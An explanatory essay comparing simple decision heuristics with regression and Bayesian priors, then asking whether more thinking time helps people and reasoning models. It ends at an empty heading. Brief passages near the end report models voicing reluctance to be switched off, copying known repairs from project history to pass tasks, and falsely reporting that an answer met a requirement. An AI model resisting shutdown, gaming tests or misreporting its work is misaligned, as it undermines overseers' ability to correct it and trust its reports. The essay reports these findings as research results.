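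*Take-the-best* also needs to know how reliable each cue is. A cue's *validity* is the share of past comparisons it got right, leaving out those in which it didn't distinguish the two options. If having a top-division football team distinguished 20 pairs of cities and pointed to the larger one in 17, its validity is 85%. The rule then works as follows:

1. Go through the cues in order, starting with the most valid.
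2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

The two rules can disagree, as they do about this invented pair of cities.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts trade fairs | 90% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 85% | Yes | No |
| Intercity train stop | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 75% | No | Yes |
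| University | 70% | No | Yes |

Take-the-best finds no difference between A and B on trade fairs, so it moves on to the football team and chooses A after looking up two cues. Tallying looks up all five cues and chooses B, because two favor B and one favors A.

*Multiple regression*, a standard statistical method, gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights on each side. It uses the weights that best fit the past comparisons, taking into account how much the cues overlap. If most state capitals have a university, for example, learning that a capital has one adds little information about its size. Regression might therefore give the football team a weight of 6, the state capital 4 and the university only 1, and choose A by 6 to 5. It has to estimate far more from past data than the simple rules do. Tallying needs only the directions of the cues, and take-the-best also needs their order.

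### The contest on 20 datasets

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and other psychologists found that equal weights, or tallying, predicted almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished listeners told Dawes that his results were "impossible". The first comparisons slightly favored tallying, because only regression had to predict cases it had not learned from.

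Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 datasets, half of them from a regression textbook, on subjects from house prices to the dropout rates of Chicago high schools. They cross-validated every method by fitting it to half of each dataset and testing it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the average results, which include two more methods. *Minimalist* is take-the-best with the cues in random order. *Naive Bayes* combines all the cues according to their validities, but treats them as if they did not overlap.

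| Method | Correct, with yes-or-no cues | Correct, with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision on average, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Gigerenzer's group had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than regression. When they asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, the experienced ones said it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

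In these averages, take-the-best beat regression only when both used yes-or-no cues, which left out information that regression could have used. To make these cues, the researchers had replaced numbers such as a house's floor area with a note of whether each was above or below the median. When they kept the exact numbers, regression gained eight points and tied with take-the-best. The tie is still impressive, because with exact values take-the-best nearly always decides on a single cue.

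Naive Bayes used every cue and did better than take-the-best, which also counts against the idea that looking up fewer cues is what helps. Naive Bayes, tallying and take-the-best all ignore the overlap between cues.

Gigerenzer and Brighton tested the effect of ignoring overlap between cues by comparing take-the-best with a more elaborate version. After choosing its first cue, this version recalculates the validity of the others for the pairs that the first cue leaves undecided, then chooses its second cue, and so on. This takes overlap into account but requires much more computation. When the task was to judge which of two German cities is larger, the recalculation made the method less accurate, reducing its performance to about the level of several complex machine-learning methods.

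### Bias and variance

It seems strange that a method should do worse by taking account of overlaps that really exist. The trouble is that it has to estimate them from limited data, and its estimates may be badly wrong. Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the randomness that no method can predict.

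Suppose the true value of something is 10. A flexible method predicts 6 after half of the samples it might see and 14 after the other half. Its average prediction is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16, and so is its mean squared error. A rigid method ignores the sample and always predicts 8. It has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4, although it is never right. Variance typically falls in proportion to the amount of data. With four times as much data, the two methods would have the same error, and with sixteen times as much, the flexible method would have the smaller error.

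A method *overfits* when it treats accidents of its sample as lasting patterns. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to samples of 30 observations from London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more bends a curve could have, the more closely it fit those 30 temperatures. But a polynomial of degree 4, which can turn at most three times, best predicted the remaining temperatures. They then simulated temperatures for an imaginary place, using a polynomial of degree 3 with noise added. A curve of degree 2 predicted these temperatures better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the curve of degree 10 can match the underlying pattern.

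Nearly all competing methods can reproduce any pattern of choices that take-the-best can make, so its advantage must come from lower variance rather than lower bias. Whether ignoring overlap between cues lowers variance depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed one artificial world in which take-the-best beat its more elaborate version and another, with uncorrelated cues, in which it lost. Take-the-best had no bias in either world, so variance explained almost all of the difference in both.

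Which method predicts better also depends on the amount of data. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reused one of the 20 datasets, which has the prices of 22 houses and ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and fireplaces. The houses form 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression when both methods learned from 20 pairs, but regression did better when they learned from 100.

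Complex methods don't always overtake a simple rule within the available data. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues reported that a neural network and other complex methods overtook take-the-best on the city question once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test included cities the methods had learned from, which rewards overfitting. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size.

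### How a strong prior turns regression into tallying

A method can reduce variance by ignoring information, or by keeping it and combining it with a prior. Parpart and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related, because certain Bayesian methods become tallying and take-the-best when their priors are infinitely strong.

They begin with *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

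‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y lists the outcomes of the past comparisons and X the cue values. The first term measures how badly the weights fit those outcomes, and the second measures how large the weights are. With θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. As θ increases, the weights shrink towards zero.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation η. The strength of the penalty is θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so a smaller η means a stronger prior.

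Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of every cue is already known. For instance, a better league position should never make a football team less likely to win. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve that covers only values with the right sign. They call the resulting model *half-ridge*.

When η is extremely small, the prior allows only tiny weights. Changing one tiny weight to another hardly affects how well the model fits the past, so the data can't shift the weights from their prior averages. These averages have the same size for every cue, about 0.8 × η. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when choosing between two options, so the model makes the same choices as tallying, which counts cues by giving each a weight of 1.

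An invented case shows the transition. Suppose two uncorrelated cues have each made 20 predictions, of which the first got 18 right and the second 12, and the noise has a variance of 1. The half-ridge model gives them these weights:

| Standard deviation of the prior (η) | First cue | Second cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0.0081 | 1.06 |

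With no limit on the weights, the better cue would outweigh two cues like the weaker one. With η at 0.1, two of the weaker cues would outweigh the better one. At 0.01, the model is almost tallying, because it gives a cue with 18 correct predictions nearly the same weight as a cue with 12.

### How a different prior produces take-the-best

Take-the-best uses the differences in validity that tallying ignores, so it needs a different prior. In their second model, Parpart and colleagues leave the strength of each cue unchanged and penalise only the corrections that regression makes for overlap between cues.

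If there are five cues, the model makes five predictions of the same outcome, one for each cue. Each prediction has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for the other four. The prior pushes only the cross-weights towards zero. With no prior, all five predictions match that of ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, the cross-weights become zero, and each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only one. For a cue with validity v, this weight is 2v − 1, so a validity of 85% gives a weight of 0.7 and a validity of 70% gives 0.4.

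The model chooses the option favoured by whichever of its predictions is furthest from zero. A cue that doesn't distinguish the options predicts exactly zero, so the most extreme prediction comes from the most valid cue that does distinguish them, which is the cue take-the-best would use. If the model instead counts how many predictions favour each option, it becomes tallying again, this time with cue directions learned from the data.

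### Intermediate priors predict best

A range of models between ordinary regression and the simple rules use all the data but give them less influence than regression does. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 strengths of the prior on the datasets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used, training the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. With the half-ridge model, some intermediate prior predicted best in all 20 datasets at every sample size. The same was true of the second model in all 20 datasets when it counted predictions. When it followed the most extreme prediction, an intermediate prior was usually best.

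The less-is-more effects did appear. With 10 or 20 comparisons to learn from, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. But in the half-ridge simulations, where every model was given the cue directions, regression beat tallying. So part of tallying's success in the earlier contests seems to come from regression getting the cue directions wrong. With data from a handful of sales, for example, regression might estimate that an extra bathroom lowers the price of a house.

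These results contradict Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if using them took no effort. The claim is often true of regression without a prior, but not of regression with a good one. Ignoring information helps a reasoner who would otherwise give it too much weight, but giving it the right weight helps more.

The free-computation test therefore gives a mixed result for the simple rules. They assume that the cues have known directions and similar weights, or that overlaps between the cues can be ignored. These assumptions are useful however fast the computer is, because the best models also rely on them in a weaker form. To that extent, the rules are heuristics that assume something about the world. But with unlimited computation, there would be no reason to make the assumptions absolute and ignore evidence against them in the data.

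Limited computation might be such a reason. Parpart and colleagues concede that the intermediate models may be intractable for the brain, in which case people could use simple rules to approximate them with less computation. Replacing a strong prior with an infinitely strong one would then be a time-saving heuristic. Parpart and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that the brain does run something like an intermediate model, and people only seem to follow simple rules because the two so often lead to the same choice. Simulations can't show which possibility is right, but experiments that put people under time pressure may help.

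### Can anyone know the right prior in advance?

Supporters of simple rules can reasonably reply that an intermediate prior helps only someone who knows which one to use. Parpart and colleagues tried many prior strengths on each dataset and saw afterwards which had predicted best. They also took the cue directions for the half-ridge model from the complete dataset, including the cases it would have to predict. Someone with ten observations of a new problem can't see in advance which strength will predict best, or take cue directions from cases they haven't seen.

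Gigerenzer and Brighton call a rule *ecologically rational* when its assumption about the world fits the environment where someone uses it. *Cognitive success* connects this approach with the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, that no method of induction is best everywhere. Someone who has to guess how much to trust the data may be safer with a rule that has nothing to adjust.

For example, the simplest way to invest in N funds is to split the money equally among them, which requires no data. One study that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe compared this rule with 14 models that calculated the best mix of funds from ten years of past returns. Across seven investment problems, the equal split came first on one measure of performance, second on another and fifth on a third, and none of the models consistently earned more. Some of the models were Bayesian, so having a prior did not by itself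 guarantee success.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a partial answer to the problem of choosing a prior. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, which is an odd thing to expect of cues that somebody picked because they seemed relevant. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pull the weights towards a simple rule instead:

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

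For tallying, w_prior gives every cue the same weight. For take-the-best, it doubles the weight at each step up the order of validity. Four cues might get weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the best cue outweighs the other three combined.

They tested the method on the same 20 datasets with 50 training comparisons. When θ is far too high, ordinary ridge regression is reduced to guessing because its weights are almost zero, while the new models follow tallying or take-the-best, which still predict fairly well. The new models' worst performance across all values of θ was therefore much better than ridge regression's. Pulling the weights towards a randomly shuffled set of regression weights did not give the same protection, so the content of the simple rules mattered.

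The reply from ecological rationality is therefore stronger against some kinds of ignorance than others. A reasoner that doesn't know how strong its prior should be can start from a simple rule and use the data to correct it, without risking much. But it still has to assume that the simple rule roughly suits the problem, and it can't check that assumption with ten observations.

### The cost of finding the order

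Take-the-best takes little effort to use, but somebody has to put the cues in order first. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated in 2002 that this takes 30,627 comparisons for the 83 German cities, because each of the nine cues has to be checked on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Critics concluded that the rule only looks simple because its users don't count the work of ordering the cues.

Finding the best order would be much harder. Nine cues can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and in 2006 Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved that finding the order that makes the fewest mistakes on a given set of comparisons is NP-hard. Take-the-best avoids this search by ranking each cue separately. Schmitt and Martignon also proved that the more elaborate version, which adjusts for overlap, fits known data better than take-the-best does. Yet take-the-best made more correct predictions in tests on real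 data, so a better-fitting order isn't always worth the extra work.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer the critics in two ways. First, people can often take the cue order from others, or inherit it through culture or evolution, so they don't all have to work it out. Second, those who do learn it themselves need very little data. In simulations on 19 of the 20 datasets, the methods learned from between two and ten objects. Using exact values, take-the-best was right 74% of the time after seven objects, close to the 76% it reached after half of each dataset. Seven cities form only 21 pairs, so checking nine cues takes 189 comparisons instead of 30,627.

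With so little data, take-the-best usually puts the cues in the wrong order. This hardly matters, because its accuracy depended only weakly on how close the order was to the true one (the correlation was never above 0.2). Accuracy depended far more on getting the cues' directions right, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 when take-the-best was trained on only two objects. Two objects are enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten are enough for 80%. The order still makes some difference, since minimalist, which uses a random order, did worse.

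Katsikopoulos and colleagues also asked 50 students in Berlin to judge the directions of 51 cues from ten of the datasets, without seeing any data. The students were right 67% of the time. For seven datasets, take-the-best made correct predictions 68% of the time when it used the directions most students chose and ranked the cues by how many students agreed on them. It did no better when it learned from half of the objects.

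For the other three datasets, the students' directions brought its accuracy down to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In one of these, on highway accidents, people expected more accidents on stretches with higher speed limits, but there were fewer. The 68% shows that common knowledge can replace a good deal of learning when it is right. It doesn't show how well intuition would work on a new problem, because the researchers divided the datasets into intuitive and counterintuitive ones after seeing how well the students had done.

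### Deriving the rules from the world and the machine together

All these studies start with a simple rule and ask how well it does. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, reversed the order and let a program find its own rules. They trained a neural network on many invented comparison tasks, each with two options, four features and ten rounds. After each round, the network learned which option had been better. The training rewarded good predictions and penalised the network for needing a long description:

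total penalty = prediction error + β × description length

The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network, and β sets how much each bit counts. With β = 0 there is no limit on resources, and the network approximates an ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its environment well.

In some environments the features always appeared in order of importance. In others a higher value on any feature never counted against an option. A third group had neither regularity. Binz and colleagues then measured how unequal the network's weights were, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

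| Regularity in the environment | What the network does with limited resources |
|---|---|
| Features in order of importance | Relies on one feature |
| Features with known directions | Weights all features equally |
| Neither | Weights each feature separately |

The limited network learned close relatives of take-the-best and tallying, but only in environments that supplied the knowledge each rule needs. The network without a resource limit trained in the same environments and did not settle on either rule. It leaned towards them in the early rounds, when it had little data, and then increasingly used weighted combinations. Binz and colleagues conclude that justifying these heuristics requires a limit on resources as well as adaptation to the environment. This fits the finding that intermediate priors predict best, since a reasoner with enough resources has no need to use an extreme prior.

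In the first of three experiments, 28 students predicted the winners of sports contests between aliens from four numbers, listed in order of importance. The students were right 68% of the time, about as often as a rule that used only the first number. Across the three experiments, a large majority of participants used simple rules when the theory predicted they would. When people knew neither the features' order of importance nor the direction of their effects, they mostly combined the features with separate weights. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use simple rules when information is free.

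This model limits storage, not time. A short description saves memory but doesn't necessarily make the network faster, so the results don't show that people use simple rules because they are in a hurry. Binz and colleagues also chose β to fit each participant's behaviour, which makes it easier for the theory to match what people do.

The earlier paper *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) shows how closely the two shortages can resemble each other in such a model. Its networks learned to choose between two slot machines, under a similar penalty for moving away from a prior that favours simple strategies. Mathematically, multiplying the penalty's weight, β, by some number has the same effect as dividing the amount of data by that number. A network whose penalty doubles therefore learns as if it had half as much data.

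## What happens when the same reasoner gets more time to think?

A shortage of data and a shortage of computation can push a reasoner towards the same simple rule, so it can be hard to tell which shortage caused the rule to fail. One way to find out is to give the same reasoner more time. It can then do some of the computation it skipped, so an error that comes from saving time should shrink. An error that comes from a wrong assumption about the world should stay the same, or even grow as the reasoner builds on the assumption.

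With more time, the chess program that looks six moves ahead would find the checkmate it missed on the seventh move. Another hour's thought would not help the person whose guess about a city was misled by a famous battle, and she might become more confident in her wrong answer if she remembered a film about the battle.

Giving the same reasoner more time is a practical version of the free-computation test, since an experimenter can't remove the limits on computation but can loosen them. The hard part is changing nothing else, especially what the reasoner knows.

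### Anchoring and adjustment

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the number of countries, and those who had seen a high number on the wheel gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number they have in mind, the *anchor*, and adjust it towards a plausible value, but stop too soon.

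Stopping early may be sensible if adjusting takes time. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman studied this trade-off in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, using a standard method of random search called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. *Pause before action* describes the algorithm as a model of adjustment in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate. She is more likely to make the change when the new value is more probable relative to the current one. After enough steps the anchor no longer matters, but after only a few her estimate will still be close to it.

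Suppose someone's first guess is 10 minutes off, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error on average. The first adjustment removes 2 minutes, the second 1.6 and the third about 1.3. If she loses 10 points for each minute of error and 15 points for the time each adjustment takes, she should stop after two adjustments, when she is still 6.4 minutes off. If she loses only 5 points per adjustment, she should make seven, which leaves her about 2 minutes off.

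The model therefore predicts that people will adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested this with a prediction game. Players saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would depart. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points, or one cent. Every player played four versions of the game, with a penalty for time (30 points a second), a penalty for error (10 points per unit), both or neither. No version had a deadline.

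In the first experiment, players chose their own starting guesses, which Lieder and colleagues estimated from the pattern of errors. In the second, players first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. A later anchor moved the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes. The table shows how far players moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

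| Penalties | Players' own anchors (24 people) | Anchors from the experimenter (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The penalty for time reduced adjustment by about 20 percentage points in the first experiment and 9 in the second. The penalty for error increased it by about 18 and 11 points. So at least part of the anchoring error came from saving time. These figures exclude 6 of the 30 people recruited for the first experiment and 17 of the 60 for the second, nearly all because they misunderstood the timeline or the penalties.

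Only the differences between the rows measure the effect of saving time. The percentages themselves don't measure the share of the bias that people overcame, because part of the gap comes from missing information. The program drew each departure time at random from the range possible for that passenger, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Even a player with unlimited time to think would have covered only part of the distance.

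Players also adjusted less when the experimenter supplied the anchor. One explanation Lieder and colleagues mention is that people take the number as a hint, because in ordinary conversation people usually have a reason for mentioning a number. If this assumption about the world causes some of the bias, more time wouldn't remove that part, but telling people the number was arbitrary might.

A rival theory, from Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, also predicts that thinking longer may not help. They proposed that an anchor makes information that agrees with it easier to recall, so someone who has just considered a high number would keep thinking of reasons for a high estimate. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* notes that this mechanism and adjustment could operate at once, and that researchers still dispute whether adjustment takes conscious effort.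 The evidence on tired people is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes earlier work in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but in its own study, waking people at night did not increase the bias.

The bus experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they can't show whether people stop a little earlier each time the penalty for time rises, as the model predicts, or switch between one fast and one slow way of estimating.

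### Simple rules against the clock

Time pressure might also show whether people use take-the-best and tallying to save computation. If they do, they should look at fewer cues when they are in a hurry. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* reports this pattern. The strategy that best matched people's decisions used four features of an object when people had plenty of time, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure.

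But a rule that uses fewer cues isn't always faster. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) gave people seven economic statistics about two developing countries and asked which would have the higher GDP. They told each person to use either take-the-best or tallying. Everyone practised their rule on 72 questions, then answered 72 at their own pace and 72 with a limit of two seconds per question. The two rules disagreed on every question, so someone who guessed would match either rule's answer about half the time.

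In the first experiment, ticks and red crosses showed which country was ahead on each statistic, and the statistics appeared in a new order every time. People using tallying could see at a glance which country had more ticks, but those using take-the-best had to find the most important statistic first. Take-the-best was slower, although it never needed more than three of the seven statistics. The deadline made people much worse at following take-the-best, while those using tallying did as well as before.

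The second experiment reversed the result. It replaced the symbols with words such as "better" and "worse" and always listed the statistics in order of importance. Now tallying was slower and suffered more from the deadline.

Both effects were large. The combination of rule and deadline accounted for 65% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained in the first experiment, and 44% in the second. These figures include only people who had learned their rule well and missed few deadlines, 179 in the first experiment and 173 in the second. In the first experiment, 26 of the 99 people assigned to take-the-best did not meet these criteria, compared with 1 of the 107 assigned to tallying.

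The number of cues is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a rule saves. If hurried people switch from one of these rules to the other, the layout of the screen may be why. The experiments don't show which rule people would choose, because Bobadilla-Suarez and Love told participants which one to use.

People made fewer mistakes without the deadline, which fits the prediction about time. But these were mistakes in following a rule. The economic statistics were invented, so nobody could check whether the rule itself was a good guide to growth. If it wasn't, extra time would only have helped people apply a bad rule more accurately.

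### One model at several effort settings

Many language models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer, so the same model can attempt the same question with more or less thought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this *test-time scaling*, which means using more computation while the model's learned parameters stay fixed. Researchers cannot hold a person's knowledge this constant. There is also some reason to compare models with people. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B wrote more reasoning tokens on items that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for item length.

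Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is less useful, because their training also differs. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that ordinary models beat reasoning models on one logic test, 58.4% to 54.1%, but either the extra thinking or the training could explain the gap.

More effort often reduces errors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models choose to protect a particular subject instead of properly comparing the physical consequences of two actions. Kimi K3 did this in about 17% of its answers at low effort and 9% at high effort. Much of the bias went away when the model reasoned for longer, even though it looks like a fixed assumption about what matters. Most of the other models tested also improved, by varying amounts.

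A little thinking can bring most of the benefit, as it did for the driver who imagined one traffic pattern before choosing a route. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), low effort was clearly better than no thinking on a fault-finding task. On a task about when to stop, the study detected no further gain from medium or high effort in 1,200 cases. Answers took longer at high effort, with 91.1% arriving within ten seconds, compared with 99.8% at low effort.

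More effort can also coincide with more errors. *CaveBench* (2026) asked two models, Sol and Gemini, 200 questions about physical apparatus shown in images. Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by apparatus, rising from 4 correct answers out of 10 to all 10 on driven pendulums but falling from 7 to 5 on a test of stress in loaded materials. Perhaps a model that thinks for longer notices more details in an image but misinterprets some of them, then reasons from those mistakes.

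The largest comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on mathematics, science questions and two kinds of computer task. At higher effort, the models usually solved more problems overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. For example, when a model called Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 21 more science questions but failed all four attempts at 5 it had solved before. On one set of 89 computer tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved 5 new tasks but failed 8 it had solved before.

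That last drop is weak evidence that thinking did harm. The models tried each computer task only once per setting, and in a smaller check with four attempts, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. A model that solves a task half the time will often solve it at low effort and fail at high effort, even if the setting has no effect.

Models did extra thinking even when it didn't change the outcome. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after an answer failed a check matched or beat the top setting for every model and benchmark tested. This approach requires a reliable way to check answers.

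### Questions whose answers depend on stored facts

Nobody can deduce a birthday. A model either learned it in training or didn't, so this kind of question is a good test of the prediction about missing information. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models three sets of factual questions and no access to outside sources. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure.

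For most models, more thinking brought little or no lasting gain in accuracy. o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Wrong answers often became more common. On one test, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's share rose by 25 points.

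The new errors came mostly from guesses at questions the models had previously declined to answer, not from questions they had once answered correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on that test were to questions it had declined at the lower setting. Two models made fewer errors with more thinking time, but mainly because they declined more often. Of the questions Grok-3 mini no longer got wrong on the same test, it declined to answer 93%.

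Zhao and colleagues also found signs of entrenchment. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. On average, wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort reasoning was eight times as long, the wrong answers still appeared further from the start, but the model spent much more of its reasoning on an answer it had already thought of.

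Information theory explains why the accuracy stayed flat. Let A be the true answer to a question of this kind, θ the trained model and Y its reply after any amount of thinking. Then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; θ)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reply can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If training left no trace of somebody's birthday, a model has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the day, however long it thinks.

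The limit applies to what a model has stored, which it doesn't always find on the first try. Zhao and colleagues report that some thinking can still be better than none. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on one test when allowed 1,024 tokens instead of 256, because it often couldn't finish its reasoning with the smaller number. Doubling that to 2,048 brought no further improvement. These gains still fit the prediction, because looking for a stored fact is itself a computation, but they show that a model can get a factual question wrong even when it has the knowledge.

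The danger of extra reasoning is clearer on questions that lack the information needed for a definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) included items whose correct response was that the answer could not be determined. Models recognised this 77.1% of the time when asked to answer directly, but the figure fell with each increase in the requested reasoning, down to 62.1%. The same instructions barely changed accuracy on control items, which was around 82%.

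### When longer reasoning makes simple tasks harder

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In the easiest task, the model is told "You have an apple and an orange", given some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits you have, which is always two.

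The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* version, they used the prompt or a setting to request more or less thinking. In the *natural* version, they left the length uncontrolled, had each model answer every question five times, and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

| Task | Example of what happened with longer reasoning | How the reasoning went wrong |
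|---|---|---|
| Counting objects among irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | It returned to the irrelevant details |
| Counting, in a question worded like a famous paradox | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate | They applied complicated solutions they had learned for the paradox |
| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Claude Opus 4's errors grew | It relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress |
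| Logic-grid puzzles | Most models did worse in the natural version | They doubted sound deductions and tried every possibility |
| Saying whether it minds being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4's share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% | It expressed more reluctance to stop operating |

The paradox questions are the clearest case of a wrong assumption. In one, the model is given the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and has to say how many rooms there are. The models recognised the famous problem and assumed the question needed a difficult calculation, as such questions usually do, but the answer is one. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added more irrelevant material to the prompt, apparently because this made the paradox harder to recognise.

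More time to think can entrench a bad assumption, but it can also undo a good one, which the simple prediction leaves out. In the grades task, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it reasoned little. This was a good assumption, since study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' actual grades. As the model reasoned for longer, it replaced this assumption with plausible ideas about sleep and stress that predicted grades less well. The result resembles overfitting, except that the model had no data to fit.

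When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours at every length of reasoning. With these examples, most of the models performed about equally well however long they reasoned. The examples gave them information that more thinking could not provide.

The size of the problem is less certain. In the worst case, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions, but only in the natural version. In that version, a confused model may keep writing, so a long answer may be a result of confusion rather than its cause. The controlled version avoids this ambiguity, and its results were weaker and less consistent. On the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 improved with more reasoning, then got worse, then recovered. Some models improved on some tasks, such as o3 on counting among pieces of code.

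Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests and acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial. Their results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Later tests suggest that the effect isn't limited to these tasks or to the models of 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider their findings on factual questions consistent with this effect, and Gemini's score on *CaveBench* fell when only the effort setting was changed.

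### What else changes when a reasoner has more time

A model with access to tools can use extra time to look things up, so it gains information as well as computation. Sun and colleagues found an extreme example in a set of software tasks where the project files included their own history, which sometimes contained the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read the repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The model had been partly copying repairs, which someone who saw only the original scores might have mistaken for working out better solutions.

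Switching thinking off doesn't always reduce computation, either. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with thinking off. It replaced thinking with trial and error, so an effort setting can change how a model works as well as how long it works.

More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a ten-step argument is free of mistakes about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step argument only about 37%. This could explain why a model sometimes does worse on a difficult problem when it thinks longer, even if it makes no false assumption about the world. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests of reasoning about what other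 people believe, and linked the harm from slow thinking to more complex tasks.

Checking can catch such mistakes, and all eight models checked their work more at higher effort on the software tasks. But a model may check for the wrong thing. In one of the other computer tasks, GPT-5.6-sol reported in its highest-effort attempt that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the official test, while its low-effort attempt passed.

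### How to make the test more decisive

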